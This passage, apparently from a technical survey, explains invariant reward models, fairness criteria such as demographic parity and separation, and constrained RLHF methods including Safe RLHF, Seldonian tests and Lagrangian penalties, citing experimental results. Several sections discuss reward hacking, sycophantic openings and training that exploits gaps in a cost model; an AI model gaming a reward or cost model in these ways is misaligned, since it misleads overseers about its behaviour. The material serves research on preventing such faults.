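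Plecko and Bareinboim come closest to continuing the work, though they don't cite it. For each kind of causal route, they split the gap in yes-or-no decisions into a part inherited from real outcomes and a part added by rounding. In the COMPAS data, rounding contributed to the gap along every kind of route they examined. They connect this to *business necessity*, the American legal doctrine that lets employers use some factors correlated with race or gender because the job requires them. Their "weak" version of the doctrine lets a decision-maker reproduce a difference that exists in the outcomes but not enlarge it by rounding. Their "strong" version permits both, and they argue that regulators should specify which one applies.

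## Does a reward model that ignores irrelevant features discriminate less and resist exploitation?

A reward model is also a predictor, and it can pick up any feature that accompanies the answers people prefer. If people tend to choose longer answers, or answers that agree with them, the model learns to score such answers higher, and RLHF then trains the language model to produce them. If the feature is someone's race or gender, the same fault can produce discrimination. One proposed remedy for both problems is a reward model whose scores stay the same when only an irrelevant feature changes.

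### Invariance and the direction of cause

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f **counterfactually invariant** to a feature Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. Here X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had been z. When Z is a sensitive attribute, this amounts to counterfactual fairness.

Ordinary datasets rarely contain both versions of a text, so developers can't check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive conditions that every invariant predictor must meet in the data developers have. Which condition applies depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

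Suppose a model predicts a film's star rating from a review and should ignore the film's genre. The reviewer settles on a rating and then writes the text:

rating → text ← genre

Rating and genre may also be associated, for example because fans of romantic comedies rate generously. An invariant predictor uses only the part of the text that genre does not affect. The only open path from genre to that part runs through the rating, and conditioning on the rating blocks it. The prediction therefore satisfies separation, meaning that it is independent of genre among reviews with the same rating, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

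Now suppose a model predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful, and should ignore whether the review is positive:

sentiment → text → votes

A hidden factor, such as the type of product, may influence both sentiment and votes. The votes are then a collider between sentiment and the part of the text that sentiment does not affect. A collider blocks the path when it is not conditioned on, so the prediction must be independent of sentiment overall, f(X) ⊥ Z. If data selection produces the association between sentiment and votes, separation can be the right condition here too.

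Enforcing the wrong condition can reduce a model's accuracy or make it more sensitive to changes it should ignore. In one test, Veitch and colleagues attached a nonsense suffix to "the" and "a" in some clothing reviews, so that these words carried information about an artificial feature. The star rating causes the text, so separation is the right condition. A penalty for violating separation cut the share of predictions that flipped with the suffix to 1.4%. With a penalty for violating independence, the share was 2.8% at best, and strong versions of that penalty damaged accuracy. In a second test, which swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps.

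### The causal reward model

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply this method to RLHF. Their diagram has two routes from the irrelevant feature to the human choice:

feature → prompt and answer → true quality → choice

feature → choice

The second route represents biased judgment, as when people pick an answer because it is long. The text comes before the choice, as with the helpful votes, so an invariant reward model's scores must be independent of the feature.

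To enforce this, the researchers use the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It compares the averages of many different functions of the scores in two groups and takes the largest difference. With a suitable set of functions it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the groups have to match in spread as well as on average. Wang and colleagues sort answers into bins by the feature, such as length, and train the reward model to minimise

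−E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

The first term is the ordinary loss for a reward model. It is small when the preferred answer y_w scores well above the rejected answer y_l. In the second term, P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m, the sum runs over pairs of bins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The target of this *unconditional* version is independence, r ⊥ Z. A *conditional* version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, and its target is r ⊥ Z | L, where L records whether people preferred the answer. If Z were race instead of length, the unconditional penalty would enforce demographic parity, and the conditional one would enforce a form of separation, measured against human choices instead of actual outcomes. Both criteria featured in the dispute over COMPAS, and here they serve as defences against reward hacking. Veitch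 and colleagues had already pointed out the connection to fairness.

The conditional version does not follow from the diagram. If people favour long answers, a short answer has to be better to win, so the short answers among the preferred ones will be better on average. A reward model that scored only quality would therefore violate the conditional version. Wang and colleagues include this version because developers mostly care about producing answers like the preferred ones.

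### Flattery, length and film reviews

To test for sycophancy, the researchers built 1,727 examples in which a user asks a question, suggests the correct answer and admits to being unsure. The phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. They trained Llama-3 8B, a language model, on this data and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.67% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one, averaged over three runs.

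The conditional penalty probably suits this test better because the researchers added the phrase after they knew which answer was preferred, so the preference influenced where the phrase appeared. Imagine a reward model that ignores the phrase and gives every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0. Of the answers with the phrase, 80% are preferred, so they average 0.8, while the answers without it average 0.2. The unconditional penalty punishes the model for this gap even though the model is invariant to the phrase, while the conditional penalty does not, because preferred answers score 1 and rejected answers score 0 with or without the phrase.

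The test is also narrower than its name suggests. Because the user's suggestion was correct, the experiment measures a verbal habit and does not test whether a model will endorse falsehoods.

Wang and colleagues compared 60 models trained with the conditional penalty against 56 trained with an ordinary reward model, many of them with an explicit length penalty. The models trained with the conditional penalty achieved a better trade-off between length and quality, but the paper shows this advantage only in plots.

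In another experiment, researchers filtered reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as price in restaurant reviews or music in film reviews. A model trained on such data may treat the concept as a sign of approval. For restaurant reviews that mentioned price, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 71% to 99% and cut the bias score from 18.9 to 0.5. It also cut the bias scores on film reviews, but average accuracy on those that mentioned the concept fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. Random guessing between the two possible answers would be about 50% accurate and also unbiased, so the lower bias scores are weak evidence that the penalty helped. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on the same film reviews to 88.0% but reduced bias less.

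### What happened to discrimination

To study discrimination, Wang and colleagues took 35,567 examples containing demographic keywords from a public dataset of human preferences and used 60 combinations of age, gender and race as the groups for the penalty. The sorting was crude because it relied on keywords such as "old", "white" and "native", which need not refer to people, and classified "gay" and "lesbian" as non-binary gender.

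They tested the trained language models on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The *explicit* questions state the person's age, race and gender. The *implicit* ones state the age and give a name that suggests the rest. Scores show how strongly each attribute affects the decision, and lower is better:

| Training | Explicit average | Implicit gender | Implicit race | Implicit age | Overall |
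|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.007 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.121 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.058 |

Both penalties lowered the overall score, but without the implicit age column, the conditional penalty does no better than the ordinary reward model. It raised the implicit gender score from 0.181 to 0.264, which is higher than before RLHF. Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.158 for the conditional penalty's three implicit scores, but the scores actually average 0.168, which would make the overall score 0.089.

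The unconditional result is better. About 60% of its improvement comes from implicit age too, but results for gender improved substantially and those for race slightly. Wang and colleagues report that the penalty had little effect on the general quality of answers, as judged by another language model.

### Equal scores can hide unequal treatment

Even a penalty of zero would not prove invariance. Suppose a reward model adds a point for a warm tone when the user is a woman and a point for brevity when the user is a man. If warm answers and brief answers are equally common, the two groups' scores can have identical distributions, yet the same answer's score changes with the user's gender. The penalty, like demographic parity, only compares groups, so it can miss violations of invariance, which requires the score to stay the same in each case. Veitch and colleagues add that even the group comparison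 can mislead if the causal diagram omits a common cause of the feature and the text. They call their conditions necessary but not sufficient, and think this gap is unavoidable without counterfactual data.

RLHF adds its own difficulty because only reward differences between answers to the same prompt matter. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes neither the ordinary loss nor the optimal policy. So when the prompt reveals the group, training can shrink the penalty by shifting one group's scores up or down without changing any answers.

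Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, separate the harmless part of a reward gap from the harmful part. They had a leading open reward model score identical answers to pairs of prompts that differed only in a stated race or gender. It scored the answer higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8%. Most of the reward gap was a constant advantage of about 0.24 points, which does not affect training. But the model also scored answers higher under the prompt they had been written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Training on this bonus teaches the language model to tailor its answers to the group.

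Their remedy compares both sets of answers under one prompt. To check the female prompt, they take the answers written for the male prompt, swap the gendered words (such as "he" for "she"), and score them alongside the answers written for the female prompt. Any constant now cancels, and training penalises the remaining difference.

In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups. AI judges rated open-ended answers on whether the substance, tone and assumed ability would stay the same for another group, and on whether the answer commented on race or gender unprompted. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered all four ratings. The new method did best, but neither it nor the three alternatives restored the invariance of the starting model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on prompts that mention no people. One alternative,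 which matched the model's word-by-word probabilities under the two prompts, did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but poorly on open-ended answers, where it inserted short demographic phrases.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) constrains reward models with fairness criteria whose names can mislead. Its "demographic parity" requires the model to agree with people's choices equally strongly in every group, which a model could do while reproducing prejudiced choices. Its "counterfactual fairness" compares group averages among cases that share a permitted attribute, such as age, and involves no counterfactual. On BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose stereotypes, the parity constraint cut one small model's bias score from 14.7 to 6.8 on questions whose context does not settle the answer, and accuracy barely changed. The baseline is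 the original language model, so some of the improvement may come from training a reward model at all.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Developers who use an MMD penalty have to name the feature in advance and label the data for it, and they may not think of the right one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models can favour the writing style of their own model family, and it mitigates only some of the biases it studies. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports a bias against African American Language. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) finds that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to take a group's perspective is not enough to fix this.

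A single bias score can also hide biases on particular features. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models. Twelve of the 16 significantly preferred sentences with gender stereotypes, and twelve preferred sentences with occupational stereotypes. None showed the opposite preference in either category. On race, seven preferred stereotypical sentences and seven showed the opposite preference. In one leading model, a preference for gender and occupational stereotypes almost exactly cancelled a preference against racial and religious ones, so its overall score looked neutral. Another model showed no preference between male and female pronouns in one test, yet had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models studied closely. A model's rank on the standard reward benchmark did not predict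 the size of its gender bias.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid naming any features. Their model splits its internal representation of each answer into two parts and calculates the reward from the first part only. A second predictor, the *adversary*, predicts people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. The model must still be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, and a further penalty discourages either part from storing unnecessary information.

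To test it, the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. This lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points, but the factored model's by only 1.7. On mathematics problems, the factored model's average reward also varied less with answer length, with a standard deviation across length groups of 0.03, compared with 0.09 for an MMD penalty aimed specifically at length. Language models trained with the factored reward gave correct final answers to 74.0% of problems of familiar types and 89.6% of problems of unfamiliar types, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for those trained with the ordinary reward. As training went on, true accuracy kept pace with the predicted reward under the factored model, but began to fall under the other reward models.

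It is unclear why the method works on the stock phrase. The phrase helps predict which answer people prefer, so the adversary pushes it out of the second part. The need to reconstruct the original would then push it into the first part, where it can affect the reward. The pressure to store little may counteract this, but it applies to stock phrases and real quality alike. It also could not separate quality from a prejudice that most of the people supplying the comparisons share, because the prejudice predicts their choices just as reliably. Yang and colleagues test invariance to length and stock phrases but not to race or gender, where someone still has to decide that the attribute should not count.

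### When the feature also carries quality

Enthusiastic shoppers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm must also discard the detail, because enthusiasm affects it. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor can therefore be worse than necessary, even when the discarded information would be useful in every setting. Reward models have the same problem with length. If thorough answers are longer and better, forcing equal reward distributions across lengths removes some of the reward they deserve.

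Avoiding stereotypes can similarly weaken a model's preference for relevant text. Ghazaryan and Dönmez asked models to choose between a stereotypical sentence that fitted its context and an unrelated sentence. Four of the five models they studied closely preferred the stereotypical sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. The fifth, which avoided stereotypes most strongly, chose the unrelated sentence 56% of the time. When explicitly instructed to continue the text, it performed similarly to the others, so the fault depends partly on the wording of the prompt. But across the 16 dedicated reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more strongly tended to have a weaker preference for relevant text.

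Sometimes the sensitive attribute should change the answer. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts by whether it should. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, race or gender should make no difference. In 379 it should, as when someone asks for notable female filmmakers or when sex changes a medical risk. In the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, the answer may change or stay the same. They then trained on all three kinds but enforced invariance only on the first. This preserved the quality of answers that needed the demographic information, whereas ordinary training had lowered it.

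An AI model assigned the labels under a policy that the researchers developed with domain experts. The researchers acknowledge that the labels rest on contestable moral claims. They plan to release the prompt pairs without the scoring rubrics to avoid presenting their own judgments as the correct ones.

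## How is a system trained to stay within a stated limit?

Developers choose the strength λ of the previous section's reward-model penalties by hand. The unwanted behaviour remains if the penalty is too weak, and the model gets worse at everything else if it is too strong, which developers find out only after training. In *constrained optimisation*, developers instead decide how much of the behaviour they will accept, and training finds the penalty strength that keeps the model within that limit. Nabi and Shpitser's limit on path-specific effects is a constraint of this kind.

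### A price for breaking the limit

Suppose a company can choose among three policies for an assistant and wants at most 6% of the assistant's answers to be harmful. The last three columns give the scores the method below assigns to each policy.

| Policy | Usefulness | Harm rate | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.25 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.825 | 0.78 |
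| B | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.825 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.675 | 0.72 |

Policy A exceeds the limit, so B is the best single policy, but the company can do better by mixing the two. If it uses A for a randomly chosen fraction p of answers and B for the rest, the harm rate is 0.04 + 0.08p, which reaches the limit at p = 0.25. Usefulness is then 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.825.

Write R(π) for a policy's usefulness, H(π) for its harm rate and h for the limit. The *Lagrangian* combines them into one score:

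L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (H(π) − h), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier λ is both the penalty for each unit of harm above the limit and the reward for each unit below it.

To see why this helps, take one policy and look for the price that makes its score lowest. If the policy keeps within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the lowest score comes at λ = 0 and equals the policy's usefulness. If the policy breaks the limit, a higher price always lowers the score further, without end. The policy with the best worst-case score is therefore the most useful one within the limit:

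max over π of [min over λ of L(π, λ)] = best usefulness within the limit

It is usually easier to reverse the order, first finding the highest-scoring policy for each penalty weight and then the weight for which that highest score is lowest. The resulting score is never below the greatest usefulness possible within the limit, because a policy within the limit scores at least its own usefulness at every weight. The two orders give the same answer when policies can be mixed and some policy is strictly within the limit.

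In the table, the best score is 0.84 at penalty weights of 1 and 2. It is lowest, at 0.825, when the weight is 1.25 and A ties with B. This weight is the usefulness gained per unit of added harm in moving from B to A, which is 0.10 divided by 0.08. It also measures the value of a looser limit, so allowing 7% harm instead of 6% would add 0.0125 to usefulness. If the company had to pick a single policy, it could get a usefulness of only 0.80, and no penalty weight would close the gap between that and 0.825.

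Training has to discover the price as it goes. It improves the policy at the current price, measures the harm, and updates the price with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (H(π) − h))

With η = 1 and a starting price of 0, A is the best policy for 21 rounds, and each round raises the price by 0.06. At 1.26, B becomes the best policy, and each round of B lowers the price by 0.02. The process soon settles into a cycle of one round of A and three of B. Averaged over the cycle, the two policies form exactly the best mixture. But if training stops just after a round of A, the company is left with A, which causes twice the permitted harm.

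### Fair classification as a game

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to yes-or-no predictions. Its algorithm accepts any fairness criterion that consists of linear limits on averages within groups fixed in advance. This includes demographic parity and equalised odds, each with a small tolerance. Calibration doesn't fit because it groups people by their prediction, and those groups change with the classifier.

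The algorithm is a game between a learner, which chooses a classifier, and a price-setter, which chooses a price for each limit. The learner pays its error rate plus the charges for violations, and the price-setter tries to make that payment as large as possible. Each round has three steps:

1. The price-setter raises the prices of the limits that the last classifier broke, keeping the total below a cap B.
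2. The learner finds the best classifier at those prices.
3. The algorithm averages all the classifiers and all the prices so far. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from its average.

Ordinary software can carry out the second step, because the penalties for exceeding the limits become penalties on individual training examples. Suppose two groups are the same size, and one limit keeps the first group's "yes" rate from exceeding the overall rate. If the penalty for that limit is 0.1, each "yes" for someone in the first group adds 0.1 to the total penalty, and each "yes" for someone in the second subtracts 0.1, on a scale where a mistake adds 1. The classifier doesn't need to know anyone's group.

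The result is a *randomised classifier*, which draws one of the collected classifiers at random for each prediction. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its error exceeds that of the best fair randomised classifier by at most 2ν plus a sampling error, and it exceeds each fairness limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B plus another sampling error. For demographic parity, the second sampling error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, so the smallest groups get the loosest guarantee. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round.

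A randomised classifier can treat two identical applicants differently. For users who want a single fixed classifier, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of penalty weights and picking the classifier with the preferred balance of accuracy and fairness. With two groups and demographic parity, the grid has one dimension. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity or six for equalised odds, which they consider too many to search.

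They tested the algorithm on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. It matched or beat three earlier methods, within statistical uncertainty, and on most of the data it removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The code became known as Fairlearn. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the method to predictions with more than two possible outcomes and to several criteria at once. If the criteria contradict each other, as separation and sufficiency usually do, the original guarantee no longer ensures anything.

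### Separate models for help and harm

Early RLHF often used one reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, although the two conflict when a user asks for help with a crime. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separated the two goals. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

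The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* C on the harmlessness data. The cost model is trained to give the more harmful of two answers a higher score, and an extra term in its loss pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below zero.

Ideally, C(x, y) would be zero or less for every answer y to every prompt x. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues required it only on average:

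maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Developers can raise d to make the limit stricter. A multiplier rises when the average cost score is too high and falls when it is low enough, as in the A, B and C example. The limit here applies to that average rather than to the share of harmful answers (H in the example), so very cautious answers can offset a dangerous one. Nine answers that score −1 and one that scores +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero.

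The experiment started with Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and repeated the whole process three times with fresh human labels. From the second round, researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. They also rated the final model more helpful, and the gap in ratings implies that it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original.

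Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one aim for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, the best policy is the same if the weight is fixed at the right multiplier. The adjustable multiplier is more practical because training finds the weight and can change it as the model improves.

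### A limit with a stated confidence

Neither Fairlearn nor Safe RLHF can decline to return a system when the data are too few to show that it meets the limit. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a framework that can. It requires

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a is the learning algorithm, and g measures how far the system that it returns exceeds the limit. The user chooses both g and δ. If many people ran the algorithm, each on new data from the same source, no more than a fraction δ of the runs should return a system that breaks the limit. Algorithms of this kind are *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A typical one works as follows:

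1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

With Student's t-test, the bound is the average violation plus t · s/√m, where s is the standard deviation, m is the number of test cases and t depends on δ. Suppose people check policy B's answers and find that 4% are harmful. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 7.3% after 100 answers and 5.6% after 400, so B needs the larger sample to pass a 6% limit. The best mixture of A and B would nearly always fail at any sample size, because its true harm rate is exactly 6%. The candidate therefore needs a true harm rate some way below the limit.

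The 2017 preprint applied the framework to one fairness problem and one safety problem. The fairness problem was to predict 43,303 Brazilian students' university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence.

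The safety problem was to adjust insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes without making low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often made it more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with a few months of data.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, the version that Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019, added a test with five fairness criteria. Fairlearn and another fairness method each violated at least one criterion, while the Seldonian algorithms met all five without a significant loss of accuracy. To allow for sampling error, Agarwal and colleagues loosen the limits, whereas a Seldonian algorithm has to stay within them by a margin.

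Thomas and colleagues say that the framework does not prevent harms the user never thought of. The guarantee also covers the procedure as a whole, and returning "no solution found" counts as a success. If every candidate were slightly over the limit, the test would reject most of them, but any system that passed would be unsafe.

### The same test for language models

Thomas also worked on the method's extension to language models. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, start from Safe RLHF's separate reward and cost models and add a Seldonian safety test. They call the method HC-RLHF. While training the candidate, they require

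average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the limit and K sets a safety margin. They make this margin several times larger than an ordinary t-test would, because training checks the candidate against the same data again and again and can become overconfident. A multiplier enforces the constraint. The finished model then answers prompts that it did not see in training, and the algorithm returns it only if the upper bound on its average cost is low enough.

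The researchers ran the method 30 times on a small model, allowing a 10% chance of failure, and it never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. But every candidate passed its safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would reject a bad one.

Another experiment used five limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met only the three loosest, but each method had only one run per limit. As printed, HC-RLHF's final test compares the bound with zero instead of the limit τ, so the proof does not cover negative limits unless τ is first subtracted from each score.

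On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It rated them more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

This history is well documented, but it is not quite a transfer from fairness to alignment, because the framework covered both fairness and alignment problems from the start. It did give RLHF a way to account for statistical uncertainty, which earlier constrained methods lacked.

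### How far can the cost model be trusted?

The grade experiment checked its limit against students' real grades, whereas HC-RLHF checks its limit against the cost model's scores. The 30 trials also used those scores, so the trials are evidence that the statistics work, but not that people would have found the answers safe.

HC-RLHF's training also does nothing to make the limit of zero the boundary between safe and harmful answers. The method leaves out the term that Safe RLHF uses to push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, and trains its cost model only on comparisons. With comparisons alone, adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, as it does for reward models.

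Even a cost model with a meaningful zero makes mistakes. Safe RLHF's cost models agreed with the human safety labels on 95.6% of test answers in the first round and on about 85% in the next two. Suppose half of a system's answers are harmful, and a cost model classifies 85% of each kind correctly. If developers discard every answer it flags, the harm rate measured by the cost model falls to zero, but 15% of the remaining answers are harmful. Training against the cost model could raise that share by favouring the kinds of harmful answer it misses, which is another case of reward hacking.

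Safe RLHF did better than this calculation suggests. Crowdworkers found only 2.45% of the final answers harmful. The new labels and attack prompts in each round probably helped, since they let the researchers correct the cost model where it had failed.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the answer advises calling a locksmith. In another, the answer calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and tells the user not to attempt it. The cost model scored both answers as unsafe.

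They blame part of this on the comparisons. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels. Even if all five are safe, the comparisons push some scores above others, which can lift a safe answer's score above zero. Their own cost model learns only from "safe" and "unsafe" labels, and it agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time on a dataset they built. They made it deliberately strict by labeling as unsafe any information that could assist a crime, whatever the user's purpose.

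The developers could avoid relying on the cost model in the final check by having people label the held-out answers. Policy B needed only 400 labels to pass. But Safe RLHF's crowdworkers often disagreed about safety, so the developers would also have to decide whose judgment the limit refers to.

### The last model and the average model

In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out that standard guarantees for the multiplier method apply to an average over training, not to the last model. A lender can work with an average by storing many small classifiers and drawing one at random, but developers of a language model normally deploy only the last model.

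A simple two-player game shows how this kind of training can become unstable. One player chooses x to make the product xy large, and the other chooses y to make it small. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players adjust at the same time with a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by about 1.005, so they spiral slowly outwards. RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model steadies the policy, but the multiplier has no such penalty, so this instability can remain.

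To fix this, Li and colleagues have each player take a trial step, return to where it was, and then take its real step in response to the other's trial position. They prove that the last policy then converges to the best one if training can produce any probability distribution over answers. For a neural network, it converges only to a region around the best policy. The size of that region depends on estimation errors and on which policies the network can represent.

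Pandit and colleagues instead remove the moving price, and maximise

R(π) − λ · max(H(π) − h, 0)

with a fixed λ. This charges for harm above the limit but gives no credit for harm below it. In the example with A, B and C, any fixed price above 1.25 now leads to the best mixture, so developers don't have to find the exact value. More generally, a policy will exceed the limit only if the extra reward is worth the charge. The excess therefore can't be larger than the range of possible rewards divided by λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a price of 100 keeps the excess to 0.01 or less.

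That bound applies to the best possible policy under the new objective, and training may not find that policy. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty rather than calculating the one the theorem requires. Human evaluators preferred the resulting answers in about 60% of comparisons.

The limit applies to an average, despite the word "certifiable" in the paper's title. Pandit and colleagues say that limiting every single answer would make training brittle, because the worst answer would dominate it. But a 6% harm rate over a million answers means 60,000 harmful ones. An average can also hide a much higher rate of harm to one group of users, which is one reason to use objectives that protect the worst-off group.

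### Limits set after training

Retraining a large model each time a limit changes is expensive. *Inference-time alignment* leaves the model as it is and changes how its answers are selected. In *best-of-N* sampling, for example, the model writes several answers and a program returns the one with the highest score.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called LARA, which scores answers by r(x, y) − λc(x, y), where r is the reward and c is the cost. The model is fixed, so only λ has to be found. The average cost of the best policy never increases as λ rises, so a binary search on a small set of prompts finds the λ that meets the limit.

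Suppose a model is equally likely to give a bold answer or a cautious one. The bold answer has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cautious answer has reward 0 and cost −1. The drift penalty has strength 1, and the limit on average cost is zero. With λ = 0, the best policy gives the bold answer about 73% of the time, for an average cost of 0.46. With λ = 0.5, both answers score 0.5, so the best policy gives each half the time and the average cost is zero.

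In the experiments, best-of-N outperformed the other inference-time methods and came close to methods that retrain the model. The expected-cost guarantee applies to methods that sample whole answers. For methods that steer the model word by word, λ is only a heuristic. λ may also be wrong if real users' questions differ from those in the calibration set.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, combine a policy known to be safe with a new one that performs better but is untested. They cap how much more often the combined system may take any action than the safe policy would. The system behaves like the safe policy when the cap is low and like the new one when it is high. To choose the cap, they reweight records of the safe policy's violations to estimate the risk at each cap, and add a margin because the data is limited.

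The method keeps the expected loss within the chosen limit as long as the environment stays the same. The limit still applies to an average, but the loss can be something people observe directly, such as whether a laboratory can produce a proposed protein, in which case no learned cost model is needed. In one set of experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work.

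### Back to fairness

Researchers have also applied inference-time alignment to fairness. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) cite work on language models as their inspiration. They consider a system trained to maximise the total reward of several groups, when its operators later want the reward shared more fairly.

One method leaves the trained policy unchanged and multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on the action's estimated effect on fairness. A separate network, trained on records of the original policy's behaviour, estimates these effects.

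A language model's input includes its earlier words, but an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy receives only the current state. This is a problem because the fairest action depends on how much each group has already received. If one group has 10 units of reward and another has 2, the next unit should probably go to the second group. Siddique and colleagues therefore give the added network each group's running total of reward.

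The operators must be able to see each group's reward separately once the system is in use, which may be difficult outside a simulation. In experiments across several domains, the method made outcomes substantially fairer while largely preserving performance on the original task. Like LARA and conformal policy control, it steers a finished model, but it lacks their guarantees because it is designed to increase fairness, not to enforce a stated limit.

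## What must be given up when one system serves groups that differ?

Constrained training can hold a system to several limits only if some system can meet them all at once. In the COMPAS dispute, no realistic score could have satisfied both sides. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the reason is arithmetic and applies to any tool that sorts people into high and low risk.

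### The arithmetic of unequal base rates

A group's *base rate*, p, is the share of its members who reoffend. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the *miss rate* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − miss rate) · pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

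false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − precision)/precision · (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two factors are equal. The first is not, unless the base rates are equal too. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
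| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
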